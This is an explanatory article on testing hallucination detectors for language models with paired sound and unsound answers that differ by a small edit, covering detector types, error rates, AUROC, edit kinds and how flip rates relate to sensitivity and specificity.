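# Testing hallucination detectors with paired answers that differ by a small change

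## Hallucination detectors and how their errors are counted

Large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, sometimes produce fluent statements that are false or go beyond the material the model was given. These statements are called hallucinations. A hallucination detector is a program that takes a model's answer, usually with the question and any source document, and predicts whether the answer contains a hallucination. Developers use detectors to hold back doubtful answers, send them for a second check, and compare language models. Detectors also make mistakes, so researchers test them on benchmarks, collections of answers in which people, or sometimes other models, have already marked the errors.

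### Two senses of hallucination

The word "hallucination" has changed meaning. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) traces it to research on machine translation, where it meant a translation unrelated to the source text. Researchers working on automatic summaries kept that sense, and counted any part of a summary that the document did not support as a hallucination, even if it was true. Once people began asking language models questions without giving them a document, the word came to cover any fluent statement that is false about the world. Both senses are still in use. *Mycelium* (Belikova and Rykov, 2026), a survey of detectors and benchmarks, calls the first a matter of faithfulness (to a source) and the second a matter of factuality.

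Liu, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *Decision Models as Judges for Hallucination Detection*, give an example of each. In the first, a news report has three alleged attackers killed, and a model's summary of it has four. In the second, a user asks how the European Union works and the model's reply has 19 member states using the euro. There is no document to check this against, only the world, and the annotators marked the number wrong because the right one was 20. (Bulgaria's entry in January 2026 has since made it 21, so a factual standard needs a date.)

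An answer can be right by one of the two standards and wrong by the other. For example, a source passage might give Sherlock Holmes's address as 221B Baker Street, while a model answers that Holmes is a fictional character with no real address. That answer is factually correct, but it is a hallucination when judged against the source. A test therefore has to choose a standard before anyone can count errors. Here, an answer is sound if every statement in it is right by that standard, and unsound if even one is not.

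Many papers also divide hallucinations into intrinsic and extrinsic, but the definitions differ. In research on summaries, an intrinsic hallucination contradicts the source, and an extrinsic one adds something the source cannot confirm. Agnimo, Korba and colleagues (2026), in *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?*, use "intrinsic" for anything the supplied text fails to support and "extrinsic" for claims unsupported by what the model should have learned in training.

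### Kinds of detector

Some detectors compare the answer with its source. One text entails another if the truth of the first guarantees the truth of the second, and an entailment classifier is a fairly small language model trained to recognise this relation. The benchmark study *How Far Can You Get Without a GPU?* (2026) uses such a classifier as a detector by supplying the source as the premise and the answer as the hypothesis, then treating weak entailment as a sign of hallucination. Other specialised classifiers are trained on answers in which annotators have marked the errors, and some label individual words or passages. Such classifiers are cheap to run. *FaithLens* (2025) reports that its 8-billion-parameter detector cost 10 cents in a comparison where GPT-5.2 cost $15.30.

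A judge is a general language model with written instructions to look for errors. Liu, Xue and colleagues gave each judge the source, the original task, the answer and a definition of the error, and asked it to choose between two labels and give a probability for each. One of their judges was GPT-6 Sol, a general-purpose model from OpenAI. Five others were "decision models", a recent kind of system that only picks a label from a fixed set. Judging 2,675 answers cost about $11 with GPT-6 Sol and 9 cents with the cheapest decision model, Perplexity's pplx.

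Sampling methods need no source. They assume that a model's answers to a repeated question will be much the same if it has learned the fact and will vary if it is making the answer up. SelfCheckGPT, an early example, has the model answer the same question several more times and checks whether the new answers support or contradict the first. Semantic entropy groups the repeated answers by meaning and measures how widely the model's probability spreads over the groups. But Bouke (2026) points out in *Sentence-Level Context Sensitivity as a Training-Free Detector of Unsupported Content* that these methods miss an unsupported claim that the model repeats every time. Agnimo and colleagues compared 46 measures of a model's uncertainty, many of them based on sampling, and found that their link with hallucination varied widely and was often weak. In its usual form, semantic entropy depends only on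 the model and the question, so editing the answer in a test doesn't change the score.

A probe is a small classifier that takes as input the hidden states of the model that wrote the answer. A hidden state is the long list of numbers that a language model computes for each token (a word or piece of a word) at each layer. In *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation*, Obeso, Arditi and colleagues (2025) trained probes that take a weighted sum of these numbers and convert it into a probability that the token belongs to an invented name, date or citation. The probe runs while the model is writing and adds almost no computation, but using one requires access to the model's internals. If a tester edits the answer afterwards, the model has to process the edited text before the probe can score it.

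### Score, threshold and verdict

Nearly all of these detectors first produce a hallucination score, which is higher for more suspect answers. If the score is above a threshold, the detector flags the answer as containing a hallucination, and otherwise it passes the answer. A detector that scores individual words or sentences also needs a rule for combining those scores into one for the whole answer, such as taking the highest.

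Researchers set the threshold in different ways. Liu, Xue and colleagues flagged an answer when the judge's probability of a hallucination exceeded 0.5. Bouke chose his threshold using a set of labelled examples, and many detectors need a similar adjustment because their scores are not probabilities. Lowering the threshold catches more unsound answers but also flags more sound ones. Belikova and Rykov treat the threshold and the rule for combining partial scores as part of what a benchmark measures, because the same scores would give different errors with another threshold.

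### Counting the errors

A detector can err by passing an unsound answer (a miss) or by flagging a sound one (a false alarm). Sensitivity is the share of unsound answers that the detector flags, and specificity is the share of sound answers that it passes. The table shows both measures for two of the judges that Liu, Xue and colleagues compared. The answers come from RAGTruth, a benchmark in which six language models answered questions, summarised texts or described data from supplied material, and human annotators marked anything in the answers that the material did not support. The counts were calculated from the error rates that the paper reports.

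| | pplx | GPT-6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| Unsound answers flagged | 646 | 887 |
| Unsound answers passed (misses) | 297 | 56 |
| Sound answers flagged (false alarms) | 55 | 498 |
| Sound answers passed | 1,677 | 1,234 |
| Sensitivity | 68.5% | 94.1% |
| Specificity | 96.8% | 71.2% |

The judge pplx flagged 646 of the 943 unsound answers (its sensitivity) and passed 1,677 of the 1,732 sound ones (its specificity). Balanced accuracy, the average of these two rates, is about 82.7% for both pplx and GPT-6 Sol, even though pplx missed five times as many errors and GPT-6 Sol raised nine times as many false alarms.

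"Sensitivity" has only this statistical meaning here. In everyday English, the word can also mean how readily a detector's output changes when the answer changes, which is called "responsiveness" here. A detector that flags every answer has a sensitivity of 100% but no responsiveness, because its output never changes.

Prevalence is the share of unsound answers among all those a detector checks. In the RAGTruth test it was 35%. Sensitivity is calculated only from unsound answers and specificity only from sound ones, so a change in prevalence does not by itself alter them, but it does change how far a user can trust a flag. *Model validation in machine learning* (2026) gives the example of a classifier with a sensitivity of 68% and a specificity of 96%, rates very close to those of pplx. When half of the cases are positive, 94 of every 100 flags are correct, but when 5% are positive, fewer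 than 48 are. The fall is steeper for GPT-6 Sol. Among 1,000 answers of which 50 are unsound, its rates in the table would give 47 correct flags and about 273 false alarms, so roughly one flag in seven would be correct.

Many papers avoid the choice of threshold and report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. The curve plots sensitivity against the rate of false alarms as the threshold moves from one end of the scale to the other. The area under it has a simple meaning. It is the chance that a randomly chosen unsound answer gets a higher score than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting as half:

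AUROC = P(unsound score > sound score) + ½ P(unsound score = sound score)

Suppose a detector gives three unsound answers scores of 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3, and two sound answers scores of 0.5 and 0.2. The unsound answer scores higher in five of the six possible matches between an unsound answer and a sound one (the exception is 0.3 against 0.5), so the AUROC is 5/6, or 0.83. Random scores give an AUROC of 0.5 on average, and a perfect ordering gives 1.

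Measured values vary widely. On the 70-billion-parameter model Llama-3.3, Obeso and colleagues measured 0.87 for their simplest probe and 0.71 for a form of semantic entropy adapted to long answers. In *OpenHalDet*, Li, Fang and colleagues (2026) ran 16 detectors on 17 datasets and found that no family of detectors was best everywhere. On one small Llama model, detectors that use text alone, token probabilities or internal states had group averages between 0.659 and 0.665, but two detectors within the internal-state group differed by almost 0.19.

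AUROC measures how well a detector's scores rank answers, but it doesn't determine which answers the detector flags. That depends on a threshold, and the textbook *Mathematics of Data Science* (2026) notes that the curve does not single one out. A detector with an AUROC of 1 will pass every answer if its threshold is above all of its scores, so a detector can rank answers well and still rarely change its verdict.

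### What an ordinary benchmark leaves open

On an ordinary benchmark, the two randomly chosen answers in the definition of AUROC usually respond to different questions. One may be a long summary of a court case with an invented date, and the other a two-line reply about a restaurant. Besides the error, they differ in length, style and topic, and a detector can use any of these differences. If unsound answers tend to be longer, a program that only counts words will get a respectable AUROC without checking any facts. *The Illusion of Progress* (2025) found that answer length alone rivals some elaborate detectors, and Hussain and Kantarcioglu (2026), in *PARALLAX*, reached an AUROC of 0.98 on one popular benchmark just by comparing wording.

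Sensitivity and specificity also don't show whether a detector flagged an answer because of its error. GPT-6 Sol flagged 94% of the unsound answers on RAGTruth, but it also flagged 29% of the sound ones. It might therefore have flagged some of the 887 unsound answers it caught even if their errors had been corrected. The table can't be used to calculate how many, because RAGTruth contains only one version of each answer.

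If the number is the only mistake in the summary that says four attackers were killed, changing "four" to "three" corrects the summary without changing its length, style or topic. The word counter gives both versions the same score and verdict, while a detector that compares the number with the news report should flag the version with "four" and pass the one with "three". Tests with paired answers rely on this difference.

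### Detectors that perturb their own inputs

Some detectors also use small changes to text. In *Shaking to Reveal*, Luo, Fang and colleagues (2025) append a "noise prompt" to a question and its answer. The prompt starts as a sentence that shifts the tone without contradicting the content, and training then adjusts it. Their detector compares the model's internal state with and without the prompt. The training pushes true answers towards large shifts and hallucinated ones towards small shifts, so the detector flags an answer whose internal state hardly changes. Bouke removes passages from the source and leaves the answer unchanged. A sentence that draws on a passage should become less probable without it, so a sentence whose probability barely changes is suspect. He calls this effect "grounding sensitivity", using "sensitivity" in its everyday sense.

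In both methods, the detector applies the perturbation itself each time it scores an answer, before anyone knows whether that answer is correct. In a paired test, the tester edits the answer, knows whether the edit made it wrong, leaves the detector unchanged, and counts how its verdicts change over many pairs. Luo's detector could be tested this way too. It would receive the summary with "three" and the summary with "four", add its noise to each, and return two verdicts for the tester to compare.

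## What a paired record is, and when a small change is sound or unsound

A paired record groups the versions of an answer that a paired test compares. A full record contains a question or source (or both), a sound base answer, a sound variant and an unsound variant, with the edited words marked. A sound change introduces no errors, while an unsound change makes at least one statement wrong. The same standard, either the source or the facts, must apply to all the versions so that only the edit can change a label.

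The record below is an invented example. The ferry and the incident are made up, but suppose that the news report is accurate.

| Part | Text (edited words in bold) | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Source | The ferry Maren left Bergen at 7:40 on Tuesday with 212 passengers. An hour later one of its engines failed, and the captain turned back. Doctors treated three passengers for smoke inhalation. A fuel leak may have caused the failure. | |
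| Question | What happened to the Maren? | |
| Base answer | The Maren left Bergen on Tuesday with 212 passengers and turned back after an engine failed. Doctors treated three passengers for smoke inhalation. A fuel leak may have caused the failure. | sound |
| Sound variant | The Maren left Bergen on Tuesday with 212 passengers and turned back after an engine failed. Doctors treated three passengers for smoke inhalation. A fuel leak may have caused the **breakdown**. | sound |
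| Unsound variant | The Maren left Bergen on Tuesday with 212 passengers and turned back after an engine failed. Doctors treated **five** passengers for smoke inhalation. A fuel leak may have caused the failure. | unsound |

Each variant in this record differs from the base answer by one word. A detector judges the record correctly if it passes the base answer and the sound variant and flags the unsound variant. A detector will get at least one version wrong if its verdict changes with every edit or never changes.

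Many published datasets contain only some of these parts. *LLMs as Factual Reasoners* (Laban, Kryściński and colleagues, 2023) came close to the full record with SummEdits, a benchmark of edited summaries. An annotator first checked a summary against its document. ChatGPT then produced many small edits of that summary, and the same annotator labelled each result as consistent with the document, inconsistent or borderline. The finished benchmark has 6,348 edited summaries of documents ranging from US bills to scenes from Shakespeare, and 37% of them are consistent. So each checked summary has several sound variants and several unsound ones.

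### Where the design comes from

In linguistics, a minimal pair is two words that differ in one sound and in meaning, such as "pat" and "bat". The pair shows that swapping those two sounds can change a word's meaning in that language. Researchers in language processing have long used pairs of sentences in the same way. Four projects from 2019 and 2020 supplied most of what is needed to test a detector with pairs.

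Kryściński, McCann and colleagues (2019), in *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Abstractive Text Summarization*, used rules to produce training data for a detector called FactCC. They took sentences from news articles, which the articles support by definition. For sound changes, they used a translation program to translate a sentence into another language and back into English. For unsound changes, they swapped a name, number or pronoun for another, or added or removed a "not". They applied the unsound rules to the paraphrases as well as the original sentences, so a paraphrased sentence could have either label. This method produces both kinds of edit with little effort, and the labels follow from the rules, but nobody reads each sentence to check that the rule worked.

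Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, had people revise film reviews to reverse the opinion, and revise pairs of sentences to change whether one follows from the other. Some of the sentence-pair edits changed the premise, which is like editing the source instead of the answer. The workers had to make the text fit the new label, keep it coherent, and avoid unnecessary changes. The revised texts were meant for training classifiers that rely less on accidental patterns, but the same instructions work equally well for writing a test.

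Contrast sets applied the idea to testing instead of training. In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner, Basmova and colleagues (2020) asked experts to take examples from ten existing test sets and make small edits that usually change the right answer. One example pairs two photographs with a sentence about two chow dogs, and the edits change "dogs" to "cats" or "two" to "three". A contrast set is the group of versions around one original, and a model counts as consistent on a set only if it gets every version right, including the original. On the photograph task, their model was right on 76.4% of the originals and 61.1% of the edited examples, but it got every version right in only 30.1% of the sets.

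Grouping the versions matters because a model can get many single examples right without telling apart those that differ by a small change. Gardner and colleagues note that failing a set reveals a fault, but a model that passes may still fail on an edit nobody wrote. They distinguish their method from adversarial examples, which are edits chosen to change a model's decision while the right answer stays the same. Their experts wrote the edits without seeing a model's output, so that the edits would not fit one model's weaknesses.

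Contrast sets mostly supply unsound changes. *Beyond Accuracy* (Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues, 2020) introduced a systematic way to write sound ones as part of CheckList, a testing method adapted from software engineering. An invariance test makes an edit that should leave the output unchanged. For example, swapping "Cuba" for "Canada" in a message to an airline should not change a classifier's rating of the writer's mood, yet 20.8% of such swaps changed the output of a commercial system from Google. A directional test makes an edit that should move the output in a known direction. For example, adding "You are lame" should not make the message more positive.

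Neither test requires the right output for the original message, so CheckList is easy to use on unlabelled text. But a detector that wrongly flags both the base answer and the sound variant about the ferry still passes an invariance test. The labels in a paired record reveal these errors.

### Kinds of edit

The table applies common edits to the ferry answer, one at a time, and labels the results by the source.

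| Edit | Base answer | Edited answer | Label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entity | left Bergen | left Oslo | unsound |
| Number | three passengers | five passengers | unsound |
| Date | on Tuesday | on Wednesday | unsound |
| Negation | turned back | did not turn back | unsound |
| Relation | A fuel leak may have caused the failure | The failure may have caused a fuel leak | unsound |
| Strength of claim | may have caused | caused | unsound |
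| Paraphrase | turned back after an engine failed | headed back after one of its engines stopped working | sound |
| Reordering | the doctors, then the fuel leak | the fuel leak, then the doctors | sound |
| Format | three passengers | 3 passengers | sound |

Testers can also insert an invented detail. In SummEdits, 22% of the unsound summaries contain one, 78% have a changed name or phrase, 48% have a word replaced by its opposite, and 18% have an added negation. The shares total more than 100% because many summaries contain several kinds of edit. Laban and colleagues note that the mix of edits depends heavily on the model that wrote them.

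People also prefer some edits to others. For *BUMP*, Ma, Cao and colleagues (2022) paid online workers to put one error into a news summary and collected 889 pairs. When the workers could choose the error, 90 of 196 edits gave a verb the wrong subject or object, and only one gave a pronoun or similar expression the wrong referent. In another task, workers were asked for errors of reference and produced 98. Even when workers were asked for a specific type of error, the categories were unclear. Asked for an error of time, duration or place, one worker raised the value of a drug haul from $105 million to $250 million. Ma and colleagues classed this as a wrong object, but it would be a number edit in the table above. Results for a "type of error" are therefore hard to compare between datasets without looking at the edits.

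The type of an edit also does not determine whether it is sound. *Do Automatic Factuality Metrics Measure Factuality?* (Ramprasad and Wallace, 2024) gives an example of a rewording that adds two negations but keeps the meaning. Someone who "mistakenly believed" that a test was on a certain day becomes someone who "did not realize" that it was not on that day. FactCC's negation rule, which adds "not" after an auxiliary verb, can fail similarly. It could turn the end of the ferry answer into "A fuel leak may not have caused the failure". The rule would label this sentence as wrong, but it does not contradict the report, because a possible cause may turn out not to be the cause.

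Entity edits have the opposite problem, because the new name may mean the same as the old one. *ReFACT* (Wang, Preiß and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of altered science answers, uses an entailment classifier to remove such synonyms. Whether an edit is harmless also depends on the task. Swapping Cuba for Canada is harmless when a classifier is judging the mood of a message, but it is an error in a summary of a report about Cuba. A tester therefore cannot borrow a list of harmless edits from another task without checking it against the standard of soundness.

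### Corrupting and correcting

The ferry record pairs a correct answer with a corrupted copy. Wang and colleagues make such pairs from answers on a Reddit science forum, for example by changing "your DNA" to "your RNA" in an explanation of how cells replicate. The tester then knows exactly where the error is, but the method works only if the original is correct. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that some of their original summaries may already contain errors. A detector should flag such a summary both before and after an error is added, so its verdict should not change. To avoid this problem, Laban and colleagues checked every original for errors and faults of language, and only 58% passed.

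Testers can also start with a wrong answer and correct it. Ramprasad and Wallace used model-written summaries that contained errors, each paired with a version that a person had corrected with minimal edits. *GenAudit* (Krishna, Ramprasad and colleagues, 2024) published the dataset these pairs come from, along with a tool for revising or deleting unsupported claims. An advantage of correction is that models really make these errors. But a summary may contain several errors, and the new version is sound only once all of them are gone. Deleting a claim also shortens the answer, and a detector may respond to the length.

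Ramprasad and Wallace compared the corrections with harmless rewrites of the same faulty summaries. Those rewrites leave the error in place, so a detector should flag both versions. A sound change, as used here, starts with a sound answer, and a detector should pass both versions. The two comparisons are easy to confuse because both call for an unchanged verdict, but a detector that flags everything does perfectly on the rewrites of faulty summaries and fails on every sound change. The reverse is true of a detector that passes everything.

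### What "minimal" means

Most of these projects ask for minimal edits, but they do not all measure size in the same way. Some count words. *Do Androids Know They're Only Dreaming of Electric Sheep?* (2023) has annotators mark the smallest stretches of text that would need to change for a response to agree with its source. Ma and colleagues count errors instead, and allow one per summary. It is also possible to ask how far the meaning has moved. Gardner and colleagues define a contrast set as a sample of versions x′ that lie within a small distance ε of the original x:

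d(x, x′) < ε

They do not give a formula for the distance d, and leave it to experts to judge what is similar but meaningfully different.

Words and meaning come apart most clearly in the examples from Kryściński and colleagues. Adding "n't" to "Snow was predicted" reverses the forecast with the smallest possible edit. A second example, about a sheriff recalling badges from politicians, comes back from the translation program with its clauses in a different order and many of its words replaced. Its label nevertheless stays the same. (Strictly, something has changed even there: "the picture" has become "photos", which a careful annotator might count as an error.)

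Counting facts gives yet another result. Changing "Maren" to "Sula" in the ferry answer replaces only one word, but the answer now attributes the departure, the passengers and the turning back to the wrong ship. Changing 212 passengers to either 213 or 2 replaces one number and makes one statement false, so the two changes are equal whether we count words or facts. But 2 is much further from the truth, and a reader who knows anything about ferries might doubt it without seeing the report. A detector that flags 2 and passes 213 may be using the same general knowledge.

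A text often has no single smallest edit. Kaushik and colleagues gave each film review to two workers with the same instructions. Both workers changed only about a quarter of the places that either one changed, and the overlap was even smaller for long reviews. Two careful testers could therefore produce different records from one answer, and a detector might handle one record well and the other badly.

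When testing a detector, it is usually better for an unsound change to alter one fact, in as few words as will leave the answer coherent. A looser rewrite brings back differences of length and style, which the pair was meant to remove. A sound change alters no facts, so the tester can choose its size, using a one-word synonym to match the unsound edit or a full paraphrase to test the detector on more new wording. Howard, Singer and colleagues (2022), in *NeuroCounterfactuals*, argue that small edits lead to simplistic changes, and generate looser rewrites that vary the language more. As training data for classifying opinions, their rewrites beat even hand-edited examples in some settings.

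### Hard cases

To label harder cases, a tester needs a more exact statement of the two standards. *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks* (Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues, 2026) provides one for answers to short questions. Let R be the reference text and c a single claim in the answer. R ⊨ c means that the text supports the claim, R ⊭ c means that it does not, and R ⊨ ¬c means that it contradicts the claim.

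Unsound by the source: for at least one claim c, R ⊭ c

Unsound by the facts: for at least one claim c, R ⊨ ¬c, or c is specific, checkable and false

Most disagreements between the two standards come from claims that are unsupported but not contradicted. The next table applies both standards to further edits of the ferry answer.

| Edit | By the source | By the facts |
|---|---|---|
| "212 passengers" becomes "about 200 passengers" | sound | sound |
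| "three passengers" becomes "some passengers" | sound | sound |
| "may have caused" becomes "caused" | unsound | depends on the real cause |
| "Bergen" becomes "Bergen, Norway's second-largest city," | unsound | sound |
| Everything after "212 passengers" disappears | sound | sound |
| "after an engine failed" becomes "with every engine working" | unsound | unsound |

Rounding 212 passengers to "about 200" is fair. Without "about", the change is harder to judge, because many readers would accept "200 passengers" as a round figure but a strict reader would not. Whether answers are judged against the source or against the facts, neither standard includes a tolerance for rounding, so the tester has to set one before labelling. Some errors only look like rounding. Kryściński and colleagues found a summary that dated the video game Space Invaders to 1970, where the article had "the late 1970's".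 No reasonable tolerance covers that error, because 1970 is outside the period.

A claim that gives less information can still follow from the source. In one of Kaushik and colleagues' examples, a woman is with a baby and four other children. "The lady has three children" contradicts this, and a worker fixed it by changing "three" to "many". However, a more general word is not always safe. *Evaluating the Factual Consistency of Large Language Models Through News Summarization* (2022) discusses replacing "Peveril Point" with "a cliff". Peveril Point may well be a cliff, but the document does not establish that, so the source does not support the new summary even if it is true.

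The standards also differ when an edit strengthens a claim. The ferry report does not support "A fuel leak caused the failure", whatever happened on board, so annotators can label the edit against the source immediately. By the facts, the sentence is sound if the leak was the cause, but a factual label would have to wait because nobody may know the cause until an investigation ends.

**True additions** are correct details that the source does not contain, such as Bergen's rank among Norwegian cities, which appears nowhere in the report. Valjakka and colleagues concentrate on this case because many benchmarks have one-word reference answers that cannot support any extra detail. If the reference is "Paris", their annotators accept "Paris, the capital of France" and reject "Paris, founded in 1887". A strict source standard rejects both. Developers often want that strictness for summaries, but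 it is a mistake in a test of general knowledge.

**Misleading omissions.** "The Maren left Bergen on Tuesday with 212 passengers" is true and the report fully supports it, but a reader will probably assume that the ferry reached its destination. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for fact-checking, treats this as a real limit of such methods, because a logically sound claim can still mislead readers who infer more than it states. Valjakka and colleagues likewise do not count an incomplete answer as a hallucination unless it contains a contradiction or a specific false claim.

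*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) treats missing context as a problem only if restoring it would change the verdict on the claim. By this test, the shortened answer is still sound, because the ferry did depart even though it turned back. A tester who wants detectors to flag such answers needs a separate standard for misleading the reader, and should not mark a detector wrong under the other two standards for passing them.

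**Contradictions elsewhere in the answer.** If an edit says the ferry turned back "with every engine working", the answer contradicts itself, because its last sentence still mentions "the failure". The edited claim also contradicts the report, so the answer is unsound by either standard, but a detector can now find the contradiction without using the report at all. The same thing happens in *Peut-on faire confiance aux juges ?* by Gharsallah, Robaldo and colleagues, where a changed date in an answer about the Fourth of July contradicts a later sentence. Changing every mention of the fact removes the contradiction but makes the edit longer. Kaushik and colleagues' rule that the text must stay coherent requires this, even though it is in tension with their rule about unnecessary changes.

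Annotators disagree about cases like these even with written guidelines. In SummEdits, about 6% of the edited summaries were borderline, and Laban and colleagues left them out. Agreement between annotators, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was 0.82 with the borderline label included and 0.92 without those cases. *FaithBench* (2024) instead keeps doubtful passages and labels them "benign" or "questionable". On a similar scale, its annotators reached 0.75 for the clear categories and 0.58 when they also had to separate the questionable cases. A tester who includes hard cases should therefore write down the rule for each before labelling, and report results for the hard cases separately from results for the clear edits.

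## How flip rates relate to sensitivity and specificity

Suppose a tester gives a detector one sound and one unsound version of an answer from each paired record, separately. For the ferry, these could be the answers with "three passengers" and "five passengers". The detector returns a verdict on each version, so each pair has one of four outcomes. The letters a, b, c and d stand for the share of pairs with each outcome.

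| | Detector flags the unsound version | Detector passes the unsound version |
|---|---|---|
| **Detector passes the sound version** | a (correct flip) | c (both passed) |
| **Detector flags the sound version** | b (both flagged) | d (reversed flip) |

The four shares add up to 1. In a correct flip both verdicts are right, in a reversed flip both are wrong, and in the other two outcomes one verdict is right.

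Researchers who test detectors of security flaws in computer code already use this table. Each of their pairs contains a function with a flaw and the repaired version of that function. *Vulnerability Detection with Code Language Models* (2024) defined the four outcomes for this task and published PrimeVul, a benchmark with 5,480 such pairs. Several examples below come from code, because the arithmetic is the same and the published results often include all four outcomes.

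### From four outcomes to the usual rates

A detector flags the unsound version in a correct flip and when it flags both versions. It passes the sound version in a correct flip and when it passes both. Therefore:

sensitivity = a + b

specificity = a + c

Medical statisticians often combine these two rates into Youden's J, which is sensitivity + specificity − 1. Replacing the 1 with a + b + c + d gives:

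J = (a + b) + (a + c) − (a + b + c + d) = a − d

J is also the share of unsound versions that the detector flags minus the share of sound versions that it flags. It runs from −1 to 1, and it is 0 when the detector flags both kinds equally often. The flip rate counts changes of verdict in either direction:

flip rate = a + d = J + 2d

So the flip rate exceeds J by twice the share of reversed flips, d. Saha, Suresh and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason About Implicit Multimodal Harm*, report both a flip rate and a correct flip rate, and subtracting the second from the first gives d. They tested models on detecting harmful combinations of a picture and a caption, and edited one of the two so that the correct label changed. The flip rate stayed below 50% in almost every setting, and the correct flip rate peaked at 35%.

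*AEGIS* (2026), a paper on a code-flaw detector, calls the quantity a − d "VP-S". Cichoń and Dmitruk (2026) call it the "net score" in *A Function-Level Vulnerability Score Measures Flag Rate More Than the Model*.

Subtracting specificity from sensitivity gives b − c, which shows which verdict a model leans towards, not how responsive it is to the edit. *NumPert* (2025) alters the numbers in claims, asks language models whether the claims are true, and reports how accuracy changes. When the edit makes a true claim false and the model has only two labels to choose from, that change is sensitivity minus specificity. A model that calls every claim true drops from 100% accuracy to 0%, but a perfect model and a model that tosses a coin both show no change on average. The difference can be zero whatever the value of J.

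### What the two rates leave open

A report that gives only sensitivity and specificity determines J, but it doesn't determine how many pairs the detector got completely right. Since a = J + d, and d cannot be negative, a is at least J. It also cannot be negative itself. And because correct flips form part of both sensitivity and specificity, a cannot exceed either of them:

max(0, J) ≤ a ≤ min(sensitivity, specificity)

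The flip rate equals 2a − J, so it has limits as well:

|J| ≤ flip rate ≤ 1 − |sensitivity − specificity|

In *Probabilities of Causation*, Tian and Pearl (2013) derived the same bounds on a when studying how many people would fall ill if exposed to something and stay healthy otherwise. A trial can measure the rate of illness in exposed and unexposed groups, but nobody can be in both groups, so the trial gives two rates and no pairs. Tian and Pearl proved that no tighter bounds are possible without further data or assumptions. A detector can judge both versions of an answer, so testing it does give pairs. *Mitigating fix reversal* (2026) makes this point about pairs of code.

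The bounds can be wide. If sensitivity is 0.8 and specificity is 0.7, then J is 0.5, a can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.7, and the flip rate can be anywhere from 0.5 to 0.9. The table shows three detectors with this sensitivity and specificity, each tested on 100 pairs.

| | No reversed flips | Independent verdicts | As many reversed flips as possible |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct flips (a) | 50 | 56 | 70 |
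| Both flagged (b) | 30 | 24 | 10 |
| Both passed (c) | 20 | 14 | 0 |
| Reversed flips (d) | 0 | 6 | 20 |
| Flip rate | 0.50 | 0.62 | 0.90 |
| J | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

In the middle column, the verdicts on the two versions are independent, so the share of correct flips is 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56 and the share of reversed flips is 0.2 × 0.3 = 0.06.

Each of the three detectors misses 20 unsound versions and raises 30 false alarms. With no reversed flips, those 50 errors fall on 50 different pairs. For the detector in the last column, 20 pairs contain two errors each, so the errors fall on only 30 pairs. That detector changes its verdict far more often than the others, but it is no more accurate. At a fixed sensitivity and specificity, each extra reversed flip comes with one extra correct flip.

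Real detectors seem closer to the left-hand column. Cichoń and Dmitruk asked 68 language models whether functions contained security flaws, and took the majority verdict from three attempts on each function. The next table shows results for four of the models on the same 1,000 pairs. The last four columns are calculated from the outcome rates using the formulas above.

| Model | a | b | c | d | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Flip rate |
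|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| grok-4.3 | 0.254 | 0.530 | 0.179 | 0.037 | 0.784 | 0.433 | 0.217 | 0.291 |
| claude-opus-4.8 | 0.177 | 0.533 | 0.271 | 0.019 | 0.710 | 0.448 | 0.158 | 0.196 |
| qwen3-8b | 0.207 | 0.443 | 0.237 | 0.112 | 0.650 | 0.444 | 0.095 | 0.319 |
| gpt-5.2 | 0.111 | 0.819 | 0.051 | 0.019 | 0.930 | 0.162 | 0.092 | 0.130 |

The small model qwen3-8b has the highest flip rate of the four, but more than a third of its flips are in the wrong direction. It has more correct flips than claude-opus-4.8 but a lower J. Ranking these models by flip rate, correct flips or J gives three different orders.

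For claude-opus-4.8, multiplying sensitivity by specificity would predict correct flips on 32% of pairs, but the actual figure is 18%, just above the lower bound of 16%. Cichoń and Dmitruk found that 64 of the 68 models gave both functions in a pair the same verdict more often than independence would predict, which is unsurprising when the two functions share most of their text. A reader who has only the two rates should therefore not assume independence to estimate the table of paired verdicts.

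If a detector never makes a reversed flip, then a, J and the flip rate are equal, and sensitivity and specificity determine the whole table. Tian and Pearl call the assumption of no reversed flips monotonicity. It nearly holds for claude-opus-4.8 and clearly fails for qwen3-8b, so it needs checking for each detector.

Besides the two rates, the paired table therefore shows only how often a miss and a false alarm fall on the same pair. This matters to a developer who wants to know how often correcting an answer will clear its flag. The pairing does not affect the detector's measured average accuracy, because J would be the same if the tester shuffled the pairs. The table also does not show whether a flip was due to the edit's meaning, its wording or random variation.

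Pairing the texts is useful even if a report gives only J. The word counter described earlier can have a positive J on an ordinary benchmark, but its J is exactly 0 on pairs whose versions have the same number of words.

### Extreme detectors

Some very simple detectors show what each number can hide.

| Detector | a | b | c | d | Sensitivity | Specificity | J | Flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
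| Always flags | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always passes | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Tosses a coin | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | −1 | 1 |
| Always right | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A detector that is always wrong has the same perfect flip rate as one that is always right. (*A Low Grounding Score Is Not an Ungrounded Judge* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) makes a similar point about a score for judges of images.) A high flip rate therefore counts in a detector's favour only if its verdicts flip in the right direction. J takes direction into account, and it is 0 for every detector that ignores the edit.

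The coin is a special case of a detector that flags each version with some fixed probability p, whatever the text:

a = d = p(1 − p), b = p², c = (1 − p)²

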